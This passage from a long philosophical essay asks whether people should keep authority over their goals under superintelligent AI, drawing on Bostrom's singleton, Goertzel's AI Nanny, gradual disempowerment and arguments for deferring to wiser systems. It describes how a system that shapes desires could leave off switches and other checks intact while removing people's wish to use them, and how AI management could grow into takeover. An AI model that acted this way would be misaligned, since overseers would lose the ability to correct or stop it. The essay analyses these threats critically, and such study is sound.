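Central banks and constitutional courts are a closer comparison, since nobody elects them and they know more than the people they affect. Rost argues that democracies can safely delegate power to them because legislatures can follow what they do, judge the results and take the power back. But a superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. He tests such a system against six requirements for legitimate authority and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, but that domination under a permanent gap in ability requires new theory. The usual safeguards would also weaken together, since each depends on people being able to see what the system is doing.

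A superintelligence therefore differs from these institutions mainly in degree, but the difference is large. Human rulers need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate, and rulers are seldom much cleverer than everyone who opposes them. Still, people under a brutal dictator might be less dominated by a machine whose power had real limits. Luck quotes a 1997 passage in which Pettit himself wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain a fully republican state.

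### What this means for authority over goals

The kind master can leave his slave alone, but an assistant that advises the pharmacist about her life cannot, because it has to present one plan first and can foresee which goal she will adopt as a result. Pettit's definition of interference includes manipulating how someone understands an option. If arranging true statements to produce a chosen goal counts as manipulation, the assistant dominates her whenever it can do this at will, even if it always picks the order it thinks is best for her. Promising restraint would not end the domination, because she would need some control over how the assistant chose.

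The definition of domination does not cover all goal shaping, because a dominating agent must know that it has the power to interfere. If training led an assistant to nudge millions of people towards easier goals without the assistant or its developer knowing, nobody would have dominated those people. They would still have lost some authority over their goals, so objections to domination only partly justify protecting that authority.

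The case for people keeping control over their goals is strongest where those goals affect their ability to resist. Every check that republicans rely on, from a court case to an off switch, works only if people notice that a power is failing to serve them and want to do something about it. A system that could shape their goals could leave all the checks in place and remove the wish to use them. Sparrow assumes that people usually sense when someone dominates them, but contented people might sense nothing, so their feelings would be a poor guide to whether they were free. Pettit's recent version of the eyeball test avoids this problem because it depends on whether people have good reason to fear a power, whether or not they do fear it. By that test, people would not really control a system they could switch off if the system controlled whether they wanted to. To keep any check on a superintelligence,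 people therefore have to keep authority over their goals as well.

The pharmacist could be unfree even if she had freely let the assistant choose her goals. Those goals could still be her own by Christman's test, but if she could no longer want to end the arrangement, the assistant would dominate her as a kind master dominates someone who freely sold himself into slavery.

None of this shows that freedom is worth more than what a wise ruler could provide, and Luck may be right that losing some of it would be acceptable. It also doesn't give the pharmacist a reason to reject good advice. She could follow the assistant's judgement about every goal in her life without being dominated, as long as she can still refuse and the assistant does not control whether she wants to.

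## If a system judges better than people do, why should they still choose?

The pharmacist who can still refuse her assistant's advice about how to live has to decide when to take it. If the assistant judges better than she does, each refusal makes a mistake more likely, and it is unclear what she gains in return.

### The case for deference

Nick Bostrom stated this idea as a rule in 2014. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's, so humanity should defer to the superintelligence whenever feasible. "Epistemic" means that the rule is about what to believe.

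The usual support for such rules is the track-record argument, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies to AI. Suppose the pharmacist answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, her assistant does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, with the assistant right on 28.5% and the pharmacist right on 3.5%, so the assistant is right in about 89% of their disagreements. Unless she can tell which disagreements are the exceptions, she will be right less often if she sticks with her own answer than if she defers.

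Some philosophers conclude that she should replace her own reasons with the better judge's verdict. Lange thinks she should count the verdict as one reason among others. In this example both policies lead her to the same answers, but her own judgement is still useful. When she and the system agree, they are right 98% of the time, so a disagreement is a sign that she should look again. Lange thinks she should not defer if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if the system shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition would seldom apply to a superintelligence.

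Lange is writing about expert judgement on matters of fact. Bostrom had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence would also answer ethical questions more accurately than people, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach.

People have a poor record on these questions. Even Aristotle, who thought deeply about ethics, argued that some human beings are slaves by nature. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every society has committed grave wrongs without recognising them, so ours is probably doing so too. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* describes humans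 as "far from reliably human-friendly" by the standards people want machines to meet. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who puts the probability that advanced AI under human control would lead to less suffering, on average, than uncontrolled AI at only 52%.

Human values may also be unreliable more generally, beyond particular bad episodes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what AI developers should make of arguments that challenge human values based on their evolutionary origins. If natural selection gave people certain values because they helped their ancestors reproduce, that origin is no reason to think the values are correct.

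This record shows that people make serious mistakes about what to aim for, but it is not evidence that anything else would judge better. People rejected slavery through argument, revolt and campaigning, without a wiser authority to tell them it was wrong. Many of those who had accepted it were deferring to churches, courts and scholars. We also judge past errors by our present values, and a society whose values had moved in the opposite direction might also have called the change progress. An AI trained on human judgement could inherit the same faults.

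### Facts, means and ends

The pharmacist could defer to the system on how long her father is likely to need care, which is a question of fact, and on which pension would let her stop work at sixty, which is a question of means. But whether to spend those years caring for him is a question of ends.

The track-record argument works well for facts, because predictions can be checked against events. It also works for means once a person has settled on a goal, since they can see whether the plans achieve it. But nobody can say what a 95% success rate in choosing ends would be without a standard for scoring them. The person's later satisfaction can't serve as that standard, because the assistant can change how they judge their life. By Lange's first condition, then, a perfect record in medicine would prove nothing about what a person should live for.

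To get around this, Bostrom suggests that people could ask the system to estimate how they would have evaluated an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memory and more intelligence. This looks like a question of fact, which a superintelligence might be good at answering. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. People would delegate part of the work of choosing values because they may not know what they really want or what is in their interest.

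But, as with the privileged-reward rule discussed earlier, somebody first has to specify how people should think and for how long. Bostrom himself insists that being able to delegate does not make the initial choice of goal any less important. A mistake in that choice might produce a "false utopia", a state that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. So people would have to make at least one judgement about goals before the system could help them with the others.

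Means and ends are also harder to separate than the pension example suggests. If the pharmacist says only that she wants a good life, nearly everything left to decide is technically a means to it. Someone who keeps the final say over "happiness" and delegates the rest therefore keeps very little control. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, notes that there is no sharp line between discovering one's final goals and finding the means to a vaguer goal.

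### Does intelligence bring ethics with it?

A system might understand ethics very well without caring about it, or without reporting its conclusions honestly. Bostrom treats moral judgement and motivation separately, and expects designers to set the latter. Petersen argues that the two could come together without any special effort:

1. Nobody can fully program a complex goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with nobody left to use them. The system therefore has to learn what its goal is.
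2. Learning requires a standard of correctness, but if that standard were another goal, it would be the real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence. The system adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, and treats none of them as beyond revision.
3. Coherent plans have to hold together over time. Petersen describes Hortense, who does not mind the prospect of pain on any future Tuesday. She books surgery for a Tuesday without proper anaesthetic to save money. Knowing that she will want to cancel when the day arrives, she may have to hire thugs to drag herself there. She seems more like two people at war than one person with an odd preference.
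4. Software can copy and divide itself, so a system will find no sharp line between its future self and another agent that continues its goals. Looking backwards, it will find no sharp line between its own goals and those of the people who designed it, or between theirs and everyone else's.
5. Bringing all these goals into coherence is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, because his argument has several steps and they are less likely to all hold than any one of them is. He excludes systems with goals simple enough to program directly, which could still be disastrous. Because his estimate is only for ethics that arises from intelligence itself, a system that people had carefully trained to be ethical might have a better chance.

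The fourth step seems the weakest. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that favoured having children, and many use contraception without feeling incoherent. A system could likewise understand where its goals came from without adopting its makers' purposes. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to a similar argument, that a perfectly coherent Caligula might want to maximise suffering.

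### Knowing one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave two reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting people run their own lives even when others think they know better. The first was that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This was a good reply to Victorian neighbours and officials, but it is a poor one to an assistant that can predict which life the pharmacist will want based on the order in which it describes the options. She may still know things that it does not, such as how her work feels to her, but it can ask her. It would need her answers, but that would not make her the best judge of how she should live.

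Mill's second reason was that people develop perception, judgement and even moral preference only by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. He accepted that someone might be guided along a good path without choosing it, but asked what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He imagined automatons that could build houses, try cases and say prayers, and thought that exchanging the people of his own day for them would be a considerable loss.

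Lange has a similar worry about experts. A doctor who lets an AI's diagnosis replace her own reasoning gradually loses the skill she would need to oversee it. A defender of deference could answer that a wise assistant would make her practise, as a flying instructor hands over the controls at a safe height. Mill's second reason would then justify giving people choices, but not the final say when a choice is dangerous. It would justify giving them the final say in some dangerous choices too if one of the faculties worth having is the ability to take responsibility for one's own life, because people can practise this only when something serious depends on their decisions.

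Mill excluded children from his principle, and also peoples he called "barbarians", for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement. Someone could argue that the same reasoning would apply to humans under a superintelligence. But Mill spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India, and few readers now accept his exception for "barbarians". That exception is an example of how confidence in one's own superior judgement can be a moral error, even in a careful thinker.

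### Can people check a wiser judgement?

Suppose the assistant tells the pharmacist that her devotion to her father is a prejudice that later generations will be ashamed of. A system much wiser than she is would occasionally say something this strange, but so would a system that had gone wrong. If she rejects every conclusion that offends her present values, she will keep her errors, like a slave trader in 1750 who refused to believe that his business was an abomination. But if she accepts such conclusions because she thinks the system judges better than she does, she has no protection if it is faulty.

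Developers could test a system's moral judgment by training it only on texts written before 1700 and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. Passing would be encouraging, but people would mark the test by today's values, so a pass could not show that the system was right where it disagreed with them. Another approach is to ask the system for arguments. Checking a mathematical proof is often easier than finding one, and people may likewise recognise a good moral argument that they could never have invented. But moral arguments rest on premises that no proof checker can verify, and in the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI systems moved people by making more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate.

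The legal scholar John Danaher compares part of Bostrom's reasoning about superintelligence to sceptical theism, the view that people cannot infer from seemingly pointless suffering that God has no good reason to permit it. Extending the comparison to deference raises a problem. If the pharmacist assumes that the assistant may have reasons she cannot understand, nothing it recommends can count as evidence against it.

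People trust surgeons without checking each decision because they can rely on patients' results and on other surgeons to check the work. Other AI systems might check a superintelligence's judgements about which goals are worth pursuing in the same way, but people would then have to know that the checkers judged goals well, and that the systems had not learned the same mistake from the same data.

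### Wisdom that has no use for people

Tim Mulgan argues in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) that even a correct judgement about which goals to pursue might be bad for people. Followers of David Hume, he explains, believe that learning about the world cannot show a desire to be mistaken, while followers of Immanuel Kant believe that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will converge. Most discussion of superintelligence assumes that Hume was right and that a system could have any goal.

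Mulgan thinks this assumption is risky when people are trying to make a system friendly. To benefit people reliably, the system would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and see them thwarted, so it would have to be a rational agent. If the Kantians are right, its values would then converge with those of other rational agents. In trying to understand the universe, such systems might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and freely give up their earlier aims for it. That purpose might not include humans, though people tend to assume it would. Superintelligences designed to be friendly could then decide that humans do not matter and set them aside, in which case making them capable of friendliness would have left people worse off.

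The first commenter on Mulgan's post objected that neither Hume nor Kant held these views. Hume agreed that a person who wants gin will stop wanting the drink in front of them after learning it is petrol, and Kant's moral law is formal and does not specify any particular end. Mulgan's argument can still hold despite the objection, because it requires only that values might converge on something that leaves people out. He does not estimate how likely this is.

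Anyone who would defer to a system about goals without limit would have to accept even the verdict that humanity does not matter. If they instead treat that verdict as proof that the system has malfunctioned, they are still using their own judgement about goals as the final test. That response seems reasonable, but it means they never handed over the final say.

### Is choosing worth something in itself?

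The replies so far are based on doubts about whether the system judges better, whether people could know that it does, or whether its judgement would be good for them. Someone could drop all three doubts and still say that choosing has value even when it leads to a worse result.

In the 1980s, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man choosing an anniversary present for his wife. An expert could find her something nicer, but he wants to choose it himself because the present should express his own feelings and his knowledge of her. The pharmacist's decision about her father may be similar. Her father might receive the same care whoever made the decision, but only her own decision would show what he means to her.

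Some decisions don't have this kind of value. A drug dose, for example, doesn't need to express the pharmacist's character. Even when a decision does have this value, the value is limited. A person might reasonably give up some comfort to choose their own career, but would be unlikely to insist on a choice that was certain to ruin them.

A wise system would also take this value into account, and might often tell the pharmacist that she has to decide for herself. She would then be following its advice by choosing. The two policies differ only when the system judges that letting her choose would do too much harm. If it can overrule her whenever it judges this, she chooses only with its permission, and the objection about domination applies.

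### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known attempt to show that people care about more than how their lives feel. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Nozick thought that most people would refuse. In his view, they want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality that people did not make.

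If he is right, things other than pleasant experience matter, and an assistant that aimed only at satisfaction would neglect them. But people may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, only about half wanted to leave.

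We also learn little about deference from the thought experiment. If the pharmacist lets a wise system choose her goal, her father is still real and so is the care he receives. But people who enter the tank exercise authority over their goals by picking every experience from a catalogue. A person could think that entering the tank is a terrible choice and still conclude that somebody wiser should have chosen for them.

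Nozick also imagined two more machines that are closer to the present problem. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. Both have real effects, so the objection to illusion no longer applies, but Nozick still found something missing. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us". A superintelligent assistant could be a result machine for almost everything a person does. Nozick's examples make it plausible that living one's own life matters, but they do not show how much it matters or that it outweighs better results.

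### The problem with the Minds

In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, people live for about four hundred years in perfect health and can have nearly anything they ask for. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and great habitats, and are mostly responsible for how well people live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, discusses this society in *Amputation of Destiny*.

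Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds in the novels would remain even if a law stopped them from manipulating people. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who gathers the army and defeats the White Witch while the children are "just along for the ride". However well Aslan behaved, he would still have taken over the central part in the children's story. Yudkowsky asks whether people wouldn't rather live without the Minds if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom.

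He would like people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that suits them, and to decide later what other minds to create, so he does not object to greater intelligence as such. Until then, he wants superintelligence to be, if possible, a powerful process without consciousness rather than a new kind of person. He argues that superintelligent beings should stay off the "playing field" where people live, or else that new human-level minds should have emotions that let them live happily in the shadow of greater ones. The Culture's own remedy is to give its citizens good works to do among poorer civilisations. He rejects this because the Minds could do that work better and faster, and because a life that needs such a justification was not good enough to begin with.

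Several readers disagreed. One said that they would never be the main character and did not care who was, as long as the story continued. Another argued that people need the Minds for protection from those who seek power over others. A third pointed to a scene by Banks in which a Mind tells a composer that it could match his symphonies, but that this takes nothing away from him, just as helicopters don't make it pointless to climb a mountain. People also still compete at chess. These last examples show that personal achievement can survive a stronger rival, but they help less with work that people do because somebody needs it. The pharmacist can enjoy climbing a mountain even if a helicopter could take her to the top, but she would probably feel differently about developing a drug that the system could have finished much sooner.

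Another reader noted that if people grew at different speeds, some would soon overshadow others, so Minds of human origin could cause the same problem. Yudkowsky suggested separating those who grew too fast, or slowing the time they experienced. Both remedies require some authority with power over everyone, which is a version of what he wanted to exclude.

One commenter addressed the question more directly, writing that people want responsibility for their final goals but don't feel diminished by calling a plumber when the tap breaks. On this view, Yudkowsky treats losing any task as losing a destiny. The commenter is right about such repairs, but if machines take over every task, including raising children, healing the sick and governing, people may keep full authority over their goals and find that they are needed for hardly any of them.

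Robin Hanson, an economist, complained that Yudkowsky was reporting intuitions that most people might not share. Yudkowsky answered that, about final values, he could do little more than describe the images that prompted his preference. That is fair, but it gives people who would happily live in the Culture no reason to change their minds. His preference is better evidence for letting people decide whether to live among Minds than for deciding for everyone.

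### What would be left to do?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life a point if superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well. No practical purpose would then require human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental," and human nature would be fully malleable.

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In "shallow" redundancy, machines take over only paid work, and people can build a culture around art, sport, nature, conversation and food. Bostrom thinks this would be fairly easy to live with. "Deep" redundancy extends to leisure and self-improvement. People would have no practical need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if an AI could edit skills into their brains. The pharmacist could wake up knowing the chemistry instead of retraining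 abroad, but her knowledge would make no difference to medicine.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He suggests that pleasure, beauty and heightened understanding might make up for a lack of meaning, and that meaning might also survive. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. Utopia would offer better opportunities for this than the present does. Hammerton finds the suggestion plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh rich experience against lost purpose.

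Some purposes would also remain because they require a particular person to act. The pharmacist's father may want his daughter's company, which a better conversationalist could not give him. If she has promised to visit him, a machine cannot keep that promise for her.

AI could design challenges for people who need them, giving them what Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". People already live with many purposes like this. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer knows they could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but wants to succeed by the rules. Games and challenges can therefore provide a real purpose, so long as the people taking part know they are artificial.

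A staged emergency would be different. If the system floods a street so that the pharmacist can rescue neighbours who were never in danger, she has not done what she cared about doing. Her sense of purpose depends on a false belief, so here the experience machine does give a reason to object. It also matters how she came to want the challenge. If she asked the system not to help with her garden, the purpose would be her own. But if the system selected gardening for her and arranged her surroundings until she loved it, all the earlier questions about legitimate change would apply.

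If human nature could be changed, the system could take the more drastic step of removing the wish to be useful, so that nobody felt redundant. This would make people easier to satisfy, as in the earlier example of the office job. A person might choose such a change after careful thought, and it could spare them real misery. But if people could become almost anything, what they chose to want would matter more than it does now, because a lack of skill, money or willpower would no longer stop them from acting on a bad choice.

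### Which arguments survive?

Suppose the system is wise about which goals to pursue, reports its judgements honestly, and will stay wise and honest. The table shows how these assumptions affect each reason for people to keep choosing.

| Reason | If the system is reliably wise |
|---|---|
| People know their own case best | Fails, because the system can know it better |
| People cannot check its judgement | Fails only if they have some other way of knowing that it is wise |
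| Choosing develops people's faculties | Survives as a reason for practice, and less clearly as a reason for the last word |
| Its values may leave no place for people | Fails if "wise" means good for people, but survives if it means correct about value from no particular point of view |
| Choosing has value in itself | Survives, with a weight that depends on the decision |
| Superior minds take over the central role | Survives, and becomes stronger as the system becomes more capable |

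The objection to domination also still holds, since it never depended on the ruler making mistakes. All the remaining reasons support accepting somewhat worse results than the system would achieve, but only in the parts of life where it matters who decides. They therefore do little to justify keeping humans in charge of drug doses or flood defences. For a person in great pain or poverty, the harm from worse results could easily outweigh these reasons.

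The reasons that fail do so only if the system is reliably wise, and people deciding whether to hand over their goals could not simply assume that it is. They would have to rely on their own judgement, and they could not fully check the system's judgement about which goals to pursue. Doubts about its wisdom therefore still matter in practice, and they matter more if the decision is hard to reverse (the loss from that difficulty is calculated in a later section). It makes sense for the pharmacist to defer readily about facts, and nearly as readily about the means to a goal she has spelled out, but to treat advice about the goal itself as something she can reject, however good the adviser's record on everything else.

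## How could a whole society come under permanent AI management?

The pharmacist could reject her assistant's advice about her goals and still live in a society that AI systems run. Those systems might decide which hospitals stay open, how much her pension pays and what the law says. Whether she keeps authority over her goals would then depend on how much the systems control.

### Three depths of management

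The mildest form of AI management enforces only a few limits. A system might, for example, stop anyone from building a weapon that could end civilisation and otherwise leave people alone. People could still want such a weapon, so the ban restricts what they can do but leaves them in control of their own goals. This holds only while the list of limits stays short, because a system that may forbid whatever it considers dangerous could end up controlling almost everything.

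A system has more control if it arranges the circumstances in which people choose. Suppose it closes the pharmacist's hospital because machines dispense drugs more safely, and offers generous grants for study abroad. She still has the final say, but she now has to give up much more to stay with her father. Governments constantly shape choices this way, and people keep authority over their goals if they have real alternatives and can contest the arrangement. Over decades, though, such arrangements can also change what people want, because people tend to stop wanting what they cannot have.

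Management is deepest when the AI directly shapes what people want. People then lose authority over their goals, even if every option stays open to them, unless they knowingly accepted the influence and can still reject it.

### A single power at the top

Some writers have argued that humanity may need a manager. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a machine or a dictator, but also a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

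Bostrom's case for a singleton is that some problems may have no solution while many independent powers compete. In an arms race, every state would be safer if they all stopped, but a state that stops alone falls behind. A race to colonise space could use up the resources the racers wanted. A singleton that formed early enough could also stop one state or group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else, and could counteract evolutionary pressures towards ways of life that nobody would choose.

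Nick Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies, and both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. This trend is fairly weak evidence, since it has not yet produced any body that a powerful state cannot defy.

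The main danger is that the singleton turns out badly. When one state among many goes wrong, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and its people would have nowhere to go. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep varied societies within itself to reduce this risk.

A superintelligent singleton could enforce only outer limits on what people do, and work so discreetly that they hardly noticed it. But it would need the power to inspect every laboratory, to be sure that nobody was building a forbidden weapon, and the power to defeat anyone who tried to remove it. A system with those powers could also manage people's lives far more closely, and only its own restraint would prevent that.

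### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary guardian. It would exceed human intelligence, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, but would not rapidly improve itself. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include instructions to:

- help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods;
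- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who think it has misinterpreted its goals;
- hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to create much greater minds safely. Goertzel argues that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, and that as it continues, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage with less warning. He thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably bring about a good future. He says the Nanny should be temporary because a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He compares it to government, which people dislike but have come to need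 since the Stone Age.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's answers lend this objection some support. He admits that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals perfectly, and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to stay open to correction. He argues that the project only has to be better than the alternatives. That is reasonable if the alternatives are as bad as he thinks, but states might be able to control the most dangerous technologies through treaties and inspections, without a machine that governs everyone.

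The safeguards also protect people's authority over their goals less than they seem to. A Nanny that could shape people's desires could also change what a majority would oppose. After its 200 years, control passes to another AI rather than back to people. Goertzel's follow-up article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, even allows for a Nanny designed to prevent the arrival of greater minds "eternally".

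### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also come under AI management without anyone proposing it, and without any person or machine planning to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function. If AI replaced people in them, the institutions would depend less on people and be under less pressure to serve them.

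In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. But firms can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, and this difference adds to the competitive pressure that Dean Ball described. The effects can begin before AI is able to do the work. If the pharmacist expects AI to take over drug research by the time she qualifies, she has less reason to retrain, and employers have less reason to pay for her training. Fewer people then learn the skill, which makes automation more necessary.

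Culture has also depended on people. A practice that ruined its own community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that check. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

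States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can give their citizens less attention. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. Better surveillance could also stop protests before they begin.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct a bad economy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government pays the pharmacist an income from taxes on AI, she can still buy what she wants, but she then depends on a government that no longer needs her taxes.

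Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and might even lead to extinction.

The paper supports this with theory and historical comparisons, and does not estimate how likely the process is. The comparison with oil is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and remained one. But it still needed its citizens' work in the rest of the economy, so it is only a partial test of what happens when a state hardly needs them.

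### Later work on the unplanned route

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical state where elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations from AI systems that they cannot understand. In effect, the systems make the real decisions when they produce the recommendations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity could lose this capacity through many small delegations, each of which might be sensible. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with AI-assisted workers before they compete directly with autonomous AI.

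*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, the tax would itself make the state less dependent on human work, so it would protect people's incomes better than their influence. The paper also wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose citizens have little say in government, so they more closely match relative disempowerment.

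### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. In the scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and none provokes resistance that slows the process. He points to the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to recent union action over AI in the creative industries. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, since the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions.

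This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into AI management, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers, so workers have more power early in the process than late. Differences between countries might not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least influence. Resisters may also lack an obvious target. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event.

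### Tocqueville's mild despotism

People may not resist AI management if nothing about it feels like oppression. In 1840, in *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described the kind of despotism he thought democratic nations had to fear. "An immense and tutelary power", acting as a guardian, would cover society with a network of small, complicated rules. It would hinder and weaken people, without tyrannising them or breaking their wills, until the nation resembled a herd of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd. Tocqueville thought this despotism could exist alongside some of the outward forms of freedom.

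A capable system could manage a pharmacist's life without forbidding her anything. It could find a carer for her father, complete the forms, settle a dispute with the neighbours and tell her which candidate matches her views. She would gain little by refusing any one of these services, but after twenty years she and her neighbours may have no experience of arranging anything together.

Tocqueville wrote that this power would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it would instead keep them in "perpetual childhood". Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. His plan therefore depends on people becoming more capable while a machine protects them from their most dangerous mistakes, and Tocqueville gives a reason to expect that they would become less capable.

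Tocqueville also argued, as the Tocqueville scholar Halikias points out, that people who value equality dislike having anyone ranked above them and may therefore accept discipline from something impersonal, such as public opinion, the state or the market. An AI system belongs to no social class, so it might provoke less resentment than a human ruler with the same power. Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* adds that AI could manage each person individually as well as society as a whole, whereas Tocqueville had imagined uniform rules.

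Modern welfare states do a great deal for their citizens, who still argue, organise and vote governments out. This record may make his fears seem exaggerated, but those governments have also needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and obey. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need keeps governments responsive, the record is less reassuring about a state run by AI.

### Power over and power to

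In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power that help to answer whether people are disempowered if the system serves them well. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, and power *to* is the ability to do a broad range of things oneself.

AI systems could gain a lot of power to do things without taking any from people. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes more powerful, but the patients can do more too. Even power over people doesn't have to disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.

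Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power: domination, where the power over them is illegitimate; incapacitation, where they can no longer build good lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, where humans have no influence over the shape of civilisation. The table applies these terms to the arrangements above.

| Arrangement | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
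| AI enforces one ban that people agreed to and can repeal | No | No | No |
| Goertzel's Nanny, working as designed | Yes, at least for people who never agreed to it and cannot dismiss it | No | Largely, and perhaps for good once another AI takes over |
| Relative disempowerment | Unclear, since no single agent may hold the power | No | Yes, once people's influence is gone |
| Absolute disempowerment | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes | Yes |

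Good service therefore rules out only incapacitation. The pharmacist could have better health, more money and more free time than anyone today, and still belong to a species with no say over the direction of its civilisation. Bales takes this further and imagines people flourishing on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on whether the outcome would be bad.

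The pharmacist would personally lose little say over civilisation, since she has only one vote among millions. But people can now change course together when enough of them want to, and they could not do so after complete disenfranchisement.

Bales does not count it as disenfranchisement when AI systems influence civilisation by shaping what people want, though he says this raises similar issues. If the standard is whether people keep authority over their goals, this influence is at least as serious as disenfranchisement, because people would keep all their other powers but would not decide what to use them for.

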